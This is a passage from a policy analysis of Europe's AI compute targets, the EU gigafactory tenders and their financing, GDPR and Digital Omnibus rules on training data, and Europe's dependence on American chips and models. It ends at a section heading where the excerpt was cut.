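EFI states the target in one sentence of its recommendations and does not explain the range. Doubling a share of 5 percent in five years means growing about 15 percent a year faster than the world stock, and tripling it means growing about 25 percent faster:

2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15 and 3^(1/5) ≈ 1.25

If world capacity doubles every year, Europe must multiply its own by 2.3 to 2.5 every year to reach a 10 to 15 percent share. Fox and colleagues, who rely partly on Epoch AI's data, estimated in 2025 that the world stock was growing by a factor of 2.25 a year. Chips were becoming about 1.35 times as powerful each year, and manufacturers were increasing production by a factor of about 1.65. At that rate, Europe would have to multiply its capacity by 2.6 to 2.8 every year.

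The table starts from Epoch's estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026. A 5 percent share of that is 750,000.

| Yearly growth factor of the world stock | World stock in early 2031 | 10 percent | 15 percent | Yearly growth factor Europe needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 15 million | 1.5 million | 2.3 million | 1.15 to 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 114 million | 11 million | 17 million | 1.7 to 1.9 |
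| 2 | 480 million | 48 million | 72 million | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| 2.25 | 865 million | 86 million | 130 million | 2.6 to 2.8 |

How much Europe must build depends far more on how fast the world's AI compute grows than on whether the target is 10 or 15 percent, and the EU has little influence over that growth. Europe could reach the target with a modest building program if American companies cut their spending, but if they keep accelerating, its share could fall even if it builds at record speed.

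Running 48 million H100-equivalents would take about 47 gigawatts, based on the chip power and overheads that Fox and colleagues assume for Nvidia's B200. All of Germany uses about 57 gigawatts of electricity on average. Chips that did five times as much work per watt would need about 9 gigawatts, still four times the average draw of all German data centers in 2024.

The target is less extravagant relative to the size of Europe's economy. The EU accounts for about 17.5 percent of world GDP, judging by Germany's shares of world and EU output, so even 15 percent of the world's AI compute would be slightly below its share of GDP.

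EFI also does not specify whether American companies' data centers in Europe count toward the target. If they do, the EU could get closer to the target by attracting foreign investors, though this would do less for Europe's independence.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU supports compute through two programs of very different size. One of them, the AI factories program, is overseen by the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership between the EU and participating countries. An AI factory combines a public supercomputer with data and staff, mainly for start-ups, smaller firms and science. Nine were in operation in December 2025, according to EFI. The network is to have 19, along with 13 affiliated "antennas," according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

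AI factories give smaller firms free help, but they are too small to change Europe's share much. The one in Bologna has about 6,000 H100-equivalents, and the one built around JUPITER has about 24,000. Even if all 19 were as large as the JUPITER one, together they would have about 456,000, or 3 percent of the world stock of January 2026.

Gigafactories are larger and more commercial. Private consortia build and operate them, and the public sector pays part of the cost. The plan has changed since EFI described it in February 2026:

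| | Plan described by EFI | Call of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | up to 7 |
| Size of each | about 100,000 H100-equivalents | at least 75,000 chips at four sites and 100,000 at three |
| Cost of each | €3 billion to €5 billion | at least €4 billion to €5 billion |
| Public money | up to 35 percent of the initial investment | up to €10 billion of about €30 billion for all sites |
| What the public receives | free computing time | computing time that it buys |

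Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the sizes in the call, and the newer cost estimate is the European Commission's. Fox and colleagues cite a guest article by Julia Hess that puts the cost even higher, at €6 billion to €8 billion.

Under the plan EFI described, the EU would pay at most 17 percent of the investment, and the participating member states would pay at least as much. For a €4 billion gigafactory, that is up to €680 million from the EU, the same from the member states, and more than €2.6 billion from private investors. In return, the operator would give the public a corresponding share of the computing time for free.

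Under the July call, EuroHPC JU and the participating countries will instead buy computing time from the gigafactories as an "anchor customer." This shifts some risk to the builders, because a purchase contract normally pays for computing time delivered, while a construction grant pays for a building even if it opens late. In return, the builders get a reliable customer, which should make it easier for them to borrow. EuroHPC JU expects the public money to attract more than €20 billion from private investors.

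Most of the public money is still uncertain. According to Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. Member states are expected to match this, which would bring the total to about €2 billion of the advertised €10 billion. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states had not agreed on when the call opened. In 2025, Fox and colleagues still reported that the EU was providing €20 billion for gigafactories.

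### Bidders and the state of the call

EFI expected the call in early 2026, but EuroHPC JU opened it only on July 30. Eighteen member states have joined the procurement, according to european.cloud (2026). Bidding was due to close on November 12, but a week earlier EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for one part of the call, Lot 1, to February 4, 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money. Lot 2 closed on December 3, 2026. Consortia that had already submitted bids had to submit them again, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

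The extension shows how much the program depends on national budgets. A government must commit to supporting a gigafactory on its territory. Governments that committed only provisionally because their 2026 budgets were unfinished must confirm their commitments six weeks before bidding closes, according to the EuroHPC JU FAQ. If that rule applies to the new date, those governments have until December 24 to confirm for Lot 1.

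In mid-2025, 76 consortia expressed interest in running a gigafactory. An expression of interest commits nobody to invest, so the number says little about how many serious bids EuroHPC JU will receive. The known contenders include:

- **Germany.** Leading companies failed to agree on a joint bid in 2025 and expressed interest separately. Fox and colleagues list the Schwarz Group, Deutsche Telekom, Ionos with the construction company Hochtief, the state of Bavaria, the start-up Lyceum, and a consortium led by the industry network Silicon Saxony. When the call opened, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Telekom and Schwarz Digits as contenders.
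- **The Nordic and Baltic countries.** Nokia, the telecom company Telia, the AI cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage company Skeleton have formed a joint bid, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported in November.
- **Portugal.** A bid centers on the port of Sines. Portugal would spend up to €200 million on computing time and EuroHPC JU would match it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

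In the Portuguese figures, the two public contributions total €400 million, or 8 to 10 percent of a gigafactory that costs €4 billion to €5 billion. Unless the next EU budget provides more public money, private investors would have to finance the rest and find customers for most of the computing time.

### How much the gigafactories would add

The seven gigafactories would have at least 600,000 chips in total. EFI gives their size in H100-equivalents, but the call gives it in actual chips. A consortium buying in 2027 or 2028 is unlikely to choose a chip as old as the H100. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Fox and colleagues cite an estimate that 4,400 newer Rubin chips equal about 26,000 H100s, or about six H100s each.

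If the world stock grows from 15 million by a factor of 2.25 a year, it will reach about 170 million by the end of 2028.

| Chip in all seven gigafactories | H100-equivalents in total | Share of the world stock at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.6 million | 0.4% |
| GB200 | 1.5 million | 0.9% |
| Rubin generation | 3.6 million | 2.1% |

To be on course for 10 percent in 2031, the EU would need about 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Even with the newest chips, the gigafactories would supply little more than a quarter of that. The consortia can build more than the minimum, but only if they find the money and customers.

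The United States probably has about 11 million H100-equivalents today, three times as many as the seven gigafactories would have in the best case. If it kept its share of roughly 75 percent of the world stock, it would have nearly 130 million by the end of 2028, about 35 times as many as the gigafactories. The figure of 1.4 million in EFI's chart is too incomplete for this comparison.

Private companies are planning single projects on a scale similar to the gigafactory program. In Fox and colleagues' list of planned clusters, xAI's Colossus 2 has 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than all seven gigafactories would have with GB200 chips. The cloud company Fluidstack plans a campus in France for 2028 with almost 1.3 million. Some of these figures rest on unofficial reports, and the companies may never complete the projects. But the French campus suggests that a few large private investments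 could add as much to Europe's share of AI compute as the whole gigafactory program.

Stan writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) that the new sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. That is plausible, since 5 percent of the world stock was about 750,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. But doubling Europe's compute would not double its share, because the world stock would grow elevenfold in the three years to the end of 2028.

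While the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, a one-year delay more than halves the share that a given set of chips represents. Operators can recover part of this loss by buying newer chips. In 2025, Fox and colleagues expected the selection to end by mid-2026 and a gigafactory to open in 2027 at the earliest. EuroHPC JU now plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects them to begin operations within 18 months, by the second half of 2028. The later deadline for Lot 1 makes even this schedule tight.

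The program's budget also allows a rough estimate of what the whole target would cost. Spending €30 billion on 600,000 chips comes to €50,000 per chip, including buildings and other equipment. If each chip equals six H100s, one H100-equivalent costs about €8,300. If the world stock doubles yearly, the EU would need 48 million H100-equivalents for a 10 percent share, which would cost about €400 billion at that price. That is 13 gigafactory programs, or €80 billion a year for five years. In 2023, the EU's entire AI-related spending on data and equipment was €97 billion. The estimate would be lower if chips became cheaper and higher if the world stock grew faster.

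### Doubts about the gigafactories

EFI supports the expansion but partly shares the doubts about how the EU plans to carry it out. Its first concern is running costs, which the plan it examined left to private operators. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would draw about 156 megawatts, so every 10 cents in the price of a kilowatt-hour would add about €137 million a year to its costs.

Replacing chips probably costs more than electricity. EFI notes that chips become outdated before they wear out. If they account for only half of a €4 billion investment, replacing them every four years costs €500 million a year, which is more than electricity would cost even at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

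The commission fears that the EU could come under pressure to keep subsidizing gigafactories that can't survive on their own. It therefore wants gigafactories to be commercially competitive and to stop giving the public free computing time after a fixed period. The purchase model in the July call deals with the free computing time, since operators are paid for it. But if an operator has too few other customers when its public contract ends, governments will still have to choose between renewing the contract and letting an expensive facility close.

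EFI recommends opening the gigafactories in stages to limit the risk of outdated chips. Later sites could then use newer chips, and their builders could learn from earlier mistakes. Staging is sensible for an uncertain investment, but it conflicts with EFI's own five-year target, which would require very fast construction. The July call selects up to seven projects in one procurement but allows later expansion, so operators might at least add chips in stages.

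However, according to Fox and colleagues, chips that are too old for training competitive models can usually still run inference economically. An operator could train models on new chips for a year or two and then use the same chips to answer users' requests, provided enough users want the service.

EFI wants sites chosen on economic criteria, above all electricity prices and grid capacity, but the choice is also political. EuroHPC JU expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, and host governments have to help pay for them. These conditions spread the benefits and costs but make it harder to concentrate construction where power is cheapest. A company choosing on cost alone might follow Lyceum, a Berlin start-up that in 2025 planned its gigafactory in Denmark because of cheaper energy and faster permits.

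The most serious doubt is whether the gigafactories would have enough customers. In the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use much of the large AI computing capacity themselves. EFI sees no European equivalent and expects many gigafactory users to be companies with little AI experience, which would need software and advice as well as chips. It also doubts that developing and training models could keep the gigafactories busy permanently, so it supports using them for inference too.

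The case for such large facilities is weaker for inference, though. Training a frontier model requires many chips in one place, but Fox and colleagues point out that smaller data centers spread across the country are enough for inference. Some uses, such as controlling a factory, benefit from a data center nearby. A gigafactory that mainly runs inference would compete with these smaller sites and with cloud providers worldwide.

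EFI suggests that gigafactories specialize, for example in training, industry or medicine, and work closely with research institutes and start-ups. It also recommends monitoring publicly funded data centers. Combined with staged construction, monitoring could keep the EU from paying for a fourth or fifth site while the first is half empty, though it can't create demand.

Critics disagree about whether Europe is building too little or too much. Fox and colleagues regard a German gigafactory as a first step that would fall well short of what the country needs. Hess says in the title of her article that one gigafactory is enough for now. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand and the plan as risky.

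The dispute is about why Europe has so little compute. If companies want to rent more than they can get, gigafactories will fill up quickly, but if Europe lacks companies that need compute, new data centers alone will not create them. The projects that Telekom and Schwarz Digits announced outside the gigafactory program are evidence of some demand. But Telekom regards its Munich cloud as a first stage of a gigafactory, so it may have counted on public money later. A better test will be whether the consortia invest when public contracts cover only a small part of the capacity.

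### How much compute does Germany need?

Fox and colleagues answer this question with three strategies through the end of 2028. The strategies differ in how much of its own demand Germany covers and whether it trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Co-author Monika Schnitzer chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government on economic policy.

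| Strategy | H100-equivalents | Power | Share of world stock | Public support for data centers and the wider AI sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas, with 20% of demand covered at home | 850,000 | 0.8 GW | 0.4% | low tens of billions of euros |
| Use AI in all areas, with 80% of demand covered at home | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW | 1.5% | around €50 billion |
| Use AI in all areas and train German frontier models | 6 million | 5.9 GW | 2.7% | low hundreds of billions of euros |

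Fox and colleagues expected at most 225,000 H100-equivalents from known projects, about a quarter of the 850,000 that the least ambitious strategy requires. Their estimate apparently includes a gigafactory, because the existing machines and the other planned ones whose size the report gives total only about 104,000. The estimate predates Schwarz Digits' announcement of up to 100,000 chips. Even if those chips are separate from any gigafactory and each equals two H100s, Germany would reach only about half of the 850,000.

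The first two strategies are based on an estimate of total German demand. Fox and colleagues start from Deloitte's figure of 1.6 gigawatts for 2025 and assume growth of 27 percent a year, a rate that the consulting firm McKinsey calculated for the British government. This gives 4.2 gigawatts by the end of 2028, enough for about 1.9 million B200 chips, or 4.3 million H100-equivalents. One strategy would cover 20 percent of that demand and the other 80 percent.

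The starting figure for German demand in 2025 is the weakest part of the estimate. It is implausibly high as a count of installed AI chips, and it may not measure demand well either. The results are proportional to this figure. If demand was only 200,000 H100s, or about 0.3 gigawatts, the first strategy would need about 170,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 660,000. Known projects would then be enough for the first strategy.

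Actual demand probably exceeded the capacity of the chips installed in Germany, since German companies also rent computing capacity abroad. The growth rate of 27 percent a year could also be too low. Worldwide AI computing capacity more than doubles annually, and AI agents that work on a task for hours need far more compute than a chatbot that answers a question. McKinsey's model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it accounts for such uses. The figures of 850,000 and 3.4 million are best read as rough scenarios.

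For the third strategy, Fox and colleagues estimate what it would take to train one frontier model at the end of 2028. They assume that the compute for such a training run keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 to 4 a year and reaches 1.5 to 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and they assume that training uses 40 percent of this and lasts 258 days:

1.5 × 10²⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 258 × 86,400) ≈ 1.7 million H100s

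The upper figure gives 2.6 million chips. Running the model for users (inference) takes additional chips. The total ranges from 2.5 million to 9.5 million, depending on whether inference makes up 15, 25 or 50 percent of all computing work. The 6 million is the midpoint of this range. Fox and colleagues do not add the 3.4 million chips from the second strategy, although the third strategy is supposed to include the second. Leaving them out makes sense only if German models largely replace foreign ones, so that the same chips serve the same users.

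Whatever strategy the government chooses, the report recommends at least 200,000 H100-equivalents by 2028 in data centers in Germany run by German or European operators. This capacity would serve critical infrastructure and sensitive data. Fox and colleagues admit that they can't calculate this need precisely, but the goal is much closer to existing plans than any of the three strategies is.

EFI's target is for the EU to have 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute. If Germany contributed in proportion to its share of the EU's GDP, it would have to provide 2.4 to 3.6 percent. Only the third and most ambitious strategy reaches that level, and Fox and colleagues believe it would require a "whatever it takes" mentality in the government.

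Germany does not have to host its full share for the EU to reach the target. Fox and colleagues suggest that European countries could share the cost of frontier models and build the data centers where energy is reliable or cheap, such as in France with its nuclear plants or Norway with its hydropower. But Norway is outside the EU, so data centers there would not count toward EFI's target.

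## Does European data law hold back the training of AI models?

European data law slows the training of AI models and makes already cautious developers more so, but there is little evidence that it explains much of Europe's shortfall in models. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already lets developers train on personal data under certain conditions, and it applies to American companies that do business in Europe. The EU is working on an amendment that would make this permission explicit. By early December 2026, the member states had agreed on their version, but the European Parliament had not taken a position.

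### The commission's argument

EFI reasons in four steps:

1. Foundation models need vast amounts of general text, speech and images, which developers typically take from the public internet.
2. Such data contain personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a forum post about an illness.
3. The GDPR forbids the processing of personal data without a legal basis, and developers can't be sure that training has one.
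4. Developers in Europe therefore delay or restrict their models, while American companies accept the legal risk and sell the results in Europe.

It is hard to dispute that AI developers need web data and that this data includes personal data. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a foundation founded in 2008. Filters can remove phone numbers and email addresses, but not every sentence that identifies someone. EFI reports doubts about whether and how far the law allows training on such archives.

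The claim that the GDPR forbids training is weaker. The regulation lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Consent is one, but no developer can ask everyone who appears on the public web, so developers usually rely on another, "legitimate interest." It applies if the company has a legitimate purpose, the personal data is necessary to achieve it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest.

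EFI writes that, according to legal experts, a strict reading of the GDPR prohibits the use of personal data to train or operate AI systems. It cites only one article for this, from the legal magazine Legal Tribune Online. Härting, the lawyer whom EFI quotes from the article, makes the narrower point that legitimate interest alone does not justify the use of specially protected data, such as information on health, religion or political opinions. Härting expects lawyers to advise their clients to leave such data out entirely, even under the exceptions the European Commission has proposed.

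### What regulators and courts allow

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for both developing and using a model, provided that the developer meets the three conditions in the particular case. Safeguards such as leaving out certain websites or letting people object help. The board also warned that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful, unless the finished model is anonymous. The opinion gave developers little certainty, because they may learn only after training whether an authority agrees that they met the conditions.

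On May 23, 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the same test to Meta. A consumer organization had asked the court to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, partly because users could object and Meta had taken steps to make individuals harder to identify. *Die DSGVO im Omnibus* (2026), a presentation by Germany's research network DFN, cites the ruling as evidence that training on the basis of legitimate interest was already possible.

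The ruling is a limited precedent because the court decided in summary proceedings and other courts may disagree. Meta also had an easier case than most developers, since it could notify its users and offer them an objection form, while a research team that downloads Common Crawl has no contact with the people in the data.

Public universities may also need another legal basis, such as the research clauses in state law, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks. An amendment about legitimate interest might therefore not help them. Research institutions produced most of Germany's notable models, so legal doubts may affect model development more there than in a country where companies build most models.

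### The same law for American companies

The GDPR applies to companies with an establishment in the EU, and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Most of the large American AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, according to *AI* (2026) by the Austrian privacy organization noyb. American providers are therefore not exempt, although lawyers can argue about whether the law covers training that a company completed in the United States before entering the European market.

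Regulators have sometimes intervened. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training on European posts. Meta agreed and started training almost a year later. That delay was probably longer than the "several months" EFI reports for German research models.

Data protection authorities usually act after a product is on the market, and a large company can afford the risk of a fine. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is €4 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to twice its annual sales. Fines have to be proportionate, so a start-up would be unlikely to pay the maximum, but its investors and lawyers still have to consider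 it.

The asymmetry EFI complains about therefore comes mainly from differences in enforcement and appetite for risk. Stricter enforcement against American companies would also reduce the asymmetry, but would not give Europe more models. EFI prefers to relax the law for everyone.

Who would gain from a looser law depends on the type of data. American companies already train on the open web, so legal certainty about using that data would mostly help European developers who now hold back. Looser rules on users' posts and chats would favor Google and Meta, which have collected them over decades, because no European start-up has anything comparable. noyb expects American companies to gain most overall, since most EU companies have less data and capital.

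### How much of the gap does the law explain?

EFI's direct evidence is the delayed research models, which the developers eventually released for non-commercial use only. A delay of several months is serious. If the compute for frontier training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 to 4 a year, as Fox and colleagues assume, a model released six months late competes with models trained on about twice as much compute. But EFI gives no source for these unnamed cases, so readers can't check whether the GDPR was the only cause of the delays.

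Copyright law could have had the same effect. EU law allows research organizations to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, even if the copyright holders object. Commercial developers must respect such objections. A team that built its dataset under the research exception may therefore be reluctant to release its model for commercial use, regardless of the GDPR. A study for COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for wider access to knowledge, is based on eight interviews with technical leads and data experts from European AI projects, including OpenEuroLLM and SOOFI. It found that copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty constrain open-source developers. Eight interviews can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that changing the GDPR alone would leave part of the problem unsolved.

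EFI's statement that many experts rank the lack of data above the lack of compute also has a narrow basis. EFI cites one study for it, by Martinaitis and colleagues, which had not yet been published. Experts consulted by the EU's AI Office instead described computing infrastructure and energy as the most urgent priorities for the next two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. They listed legal certainty about training data among the other problems to address, along with capital and talent.

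The Finnish research organization VTT, which also did a study for the European Commission, does consider data the main bottleneck. Its *Europe's AI challenge is not regulation* attributes this to a lack of high-quality data that developers can legally use and combine, including multilingual and specialized data, rather than to regulation as such. Some of this shortage has little to do with privacy. For example, there is far less text in Estonian than in English, and changing the GDPR would not produce more.

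Comparisons between countries also suggest that the GDPR is not decisive. The French company Mistral released an open model with up to 675 billion parameters in December 2025, so the GDPR does not prevent a European company from building a large model. France has two more notable models than Germany under the same regulation, but this difference is too small to show that France handles the law better. The United Kingdom kept largely the same data protection rules after it left the EU, and it has twice as many AI companies as Germany.

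The law may still do some harm. France and the United Kingdom might have produced more models under looser rules, and nobody has measured how many projects developers abandoned at the planning stage. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents start-ups, complains that training lacks a clear legal basis and that requirements for impact assessments differ from country to country. These burdens are plausible and fall most heavily on small companies, but they can hardly explain a gap as large as the one between Europe and the United States.

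### The misuse principle

EFI's "misuse principle" for generative AI would reverse the GDPR's basic rule. Developers would no longer need a legal basis to use personal data, as long as they did not misuse it.

Suppose a woman described her illness in a public forum ten years ago, under her own name. Under the GDPR, a developer needs a justification before it trains on her post. Under the misuse principle, it could train without one and would break the law only if it misused the data, for instance by using the model to reveal her illness to employers. The developer would save time and legal fees, but the woman or an authority would have to discover and prove the abuse.

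EFI does not define misuse or say who would have to prove it, so the proposal could mean anything from a modest shift in emphasis to the end of advance control. It might also fail to give developers the certainty they want, since courts would have to spend years working out what counts as misuse.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is also a constitutional obstacle. Article 8 requires consent or "some other legitimate basis laid down by law" for the use of personal data. Legislators could try to create such a basis by passing a general permission for AI training, but the Court of Justice could strike it down if it restricted the right to data protection more than necessary.

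The strongest practical argument against relying on remedies after the fact is that they may come too late, because it is difficult to remove one person's data from a trained model. But many people whose data are in a training set will never be harmed by it, and advance control is a burden in all of those cases too.

Civil rights groups have focused on the milder amendment now before the EU institutions. One of them, noyb, argues that the amendment would let companies use data from people who were never their customers, without asking them, and that commercial interests would generally override a fundamental right. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans." These objections would apply even more strongly to a misuse principle.

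### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part deals with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and the other with data laws, including the GDPR. Only the AI Act part has become law.

| Subject | Proposal of November 2025 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
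| AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | postpone the start until technical standards are ready | adopted with fixed dates, in force since July |
| GDPR: definition of personal data | narrow it for companies that can't identify the people concerned | member states want to keep the current definition |
| GDPR: AI training on the basis of legitimate interest | allow it explicitly, with safeguards | member states agree, Parliament has yet to decide |

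The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. These duties were supposed to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need to comply. The European Commission wanted the duties to start six months after it confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than December 2, 2027, according to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

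EFI doubted in February that the institutions would agree in time. A first attempt failed in April, but negotiators reached a deal in early May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The member states' ambassadors confirmed it on May 13, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The final version sets fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards: December 2, 2027, for systems in the sensitive areas and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machines.

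The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems gives companies more time, but it does little to help the training of foundation models. It doesn't change what data developers may use, and their separate duties, including transparency and risk management, have applied since August 2025.

The European Commission proposed two main changes to how the GDPR treats ordinary personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces a person's name, would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no means of identifying the person. The second change, a new article 88c, would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI. In return, they would have to provide stronger safeguards and an unconditional right to object, according to the IAPP opinion article *EU Digital Omnibus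 amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*. A separate exception would cover specially protected data.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position on the training clause twice. A mid-April draft rejected it, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reports that the May 21 draft restored the clause. On October 21, the member states agreed on a position that includes it, now as Article 88bis. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the agreement as a simplification of the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting.

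The member states were more cautious about the definition of personal data. An early draft had already dropped the European Commission's change, and the civil rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the October position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization.

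Observers disagree about how much the training clause would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many providers already rely on legitimate interest and that the clause would settle a legal dispute. noyb reads the clause as an automatic permission and considers its safeguards empty, because the text refers only to duties and a limited right to object that are already in the GDPR. noyb believes the member states' version protects people less than the European Commission's proposal did.

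The clause's effect depends on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights in each case. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes Article 6 of the GDPR as the continuing legal basis, which suggests that they would. If so, the clause is less dangerous than noyb fears but leaves more uncertainty than developers hope. If companies no longer have to weigh these interests, developers get their certainty and noyb's criticism is largely justified.

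Outside the Council, support for some form of the clause extends beyond industry. The EU's data protection authorities said in February that they favored the clause if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe. The German bar association, Deutscher Anwaltverein, welcomes the attempt in principle but wants changes. A legal opinion for Germany's federation of consumer organizations, vzbv's *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, finds serious defects in the European Commission's draft but also aims for a rule that would reconcile consumer protection with AI development.

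Germany's position is unclear. noyb says the member states approved the text with German support, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both may be partly right. According to Rudl, the German government objected to the rules on cookies and wanted an impact assessment, so it could have supported the training clause and still rejected the package.

Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October. Developers will therefore have to work with the existing GDPR well into 2027.

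### The Commission on Competition and AI

A second German panel went further than EFI in some respects. In May 2026, the economics ministry's Commission on Competition and AI presented 20 recommendations to the government in *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*. The commission wants the government to strictly enforce rules that keep markets open, such as antitrust law, and to simplify rules with other protective aims that sometimes cause disproportionate effort, such as the GDPR and the AI Act.

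The panel recommends much simpler data protection rules and a single supervisory authority for Germany, which now has a federal authority and others in every state. This would reduce conflicting interpretations, and Germany could do much of it without waiting for the EU. The panel also wants the government to push for a broader Digital Omnibus, including changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data, longer transition periods under the AI Act, and different AI rules for business customers and consumers. The member states' October position conflicts with the panel's proposal on the definition of personal data.

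The competition panel also says that regulation should focus more on what an AI system produces and less on the data that go into it. This resembles EFI's misuse principle and raises the same question of how to protect people before harm occurs. The two panels' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because the competition panel's 14 members include managers from Telekom, SAP, Siemens and Schwarz Digits but nobody from a data protection authority or a consumer organization.

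### Sharing industrial data

Some German managers see better prospects in industrial data than in web data. According to heise online's *Commission Competition and AI*, the panel's co-chair, Rolf Schumann of Schwarz Digits, said at the report's presentation that Germany had already lost the competition in large language models but could play a significant role in the next wave. Trade secrets are usually the main obstacle to using industrial data, because the useful data belong to many different companies.

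Catena-X, a data space for the car industry, shows how sharing can work. A data space is a set of common technical standards and rules under which companies exchange data while keeping control of them. Suppose a carmaker wants to predict gearbox failures. It has the warranty records, but the supplier has the production measurements, and both are needed to find which small deviations lead to breakdowns. Through the data space, the two companies can agree which records to exchange and for what purpose.

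If they don't want to reveal the records at all, they can use multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating jointly with data that each side keeps secret. Several carmakers with similar warranty records could instead use federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting parameters.

Data protection law can matter even for vehicle data, because a vehicle identification number may be personal data for a company that can connect it to the car's owner. The European Commission's narrower definition of personal data would have made it clearer that a supplier without access to the owners' names can use the number freely.

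Few companies share data in this way so far. In a Bitkom survey from April 2025, cited by EFI, 9 percent of companies used data spaces and another 40 percent were considering it. EFI adds that EU laws on data sharing contradict each other and so fail to make sharing easier. Incentives are also a problem, because each company benefits from the others' data but takes a risk by sharing its own. The competition panel suggests that companies could be required to contribute data in return for public money, but this would not reach a large manufacturer that can do without the subsidy.

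## How dependent is Europe on American chips and models, and should it build its own?

Europe depends almost entirely on American companies for AI chips, and on American and Chinese companies for the most capable models. In June 2026, a US government order cut European users off from Anthropic's two newest models for more than two weeks. Europe could reduce the effects of such a cutoff fairly cheaply by running open models on its own machines. Training a model as good as the best American ones would cost far more than European governments plan to spend.

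### What the commission means by sovereignty

EFI considers an economy sovereign in an important technology if it can either maintain and develop the technology itself and help set its standards, or buy it abroad without depending one-sidedly on other economic areas.

Europe therefore does not have to make everything itself. A buyer with five competing suppliers in different countries is fairly safe even if none of them is European, because it can switch. The table applies this test to the main parts of AI infrastructure. The suppliers and alternatives come from EFI's assessment, and the effects of a cutoff are inferred from how each technology works.

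| | Main suppliers | Effect of a sudden cutoff | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Nvidia, with an estimated share of over 80 percent | installed chips keep running, but no new ones arrive | other American companies |
| Leading AI models | American and Chinese companies | online access ends at once, but downloaded models keep running | a few European models |
| Cloud services | mainly American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft | services can stop within hours | European operators, often with American technology |
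| Data storage | mostly American and South Korean companies | installed equipment keeps running | several competing suppliers |
| Data management software | mixed | depends on the product | some European products |

Europe depends on the United States most for GPUs and leading models, but it would feel a cutoff of models much sooner than a cutoff of chips. A company that uses an American model over the internet could lose it overnight, while a data center that already has Nvidia chips could keep working for years, gradually falling behind. If the EU received no new chips while the world's computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.25 a year, its share would fall from about 5 percent to 2.2 percent after one year and 1 percent after two.

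### Chips and the machines that make them

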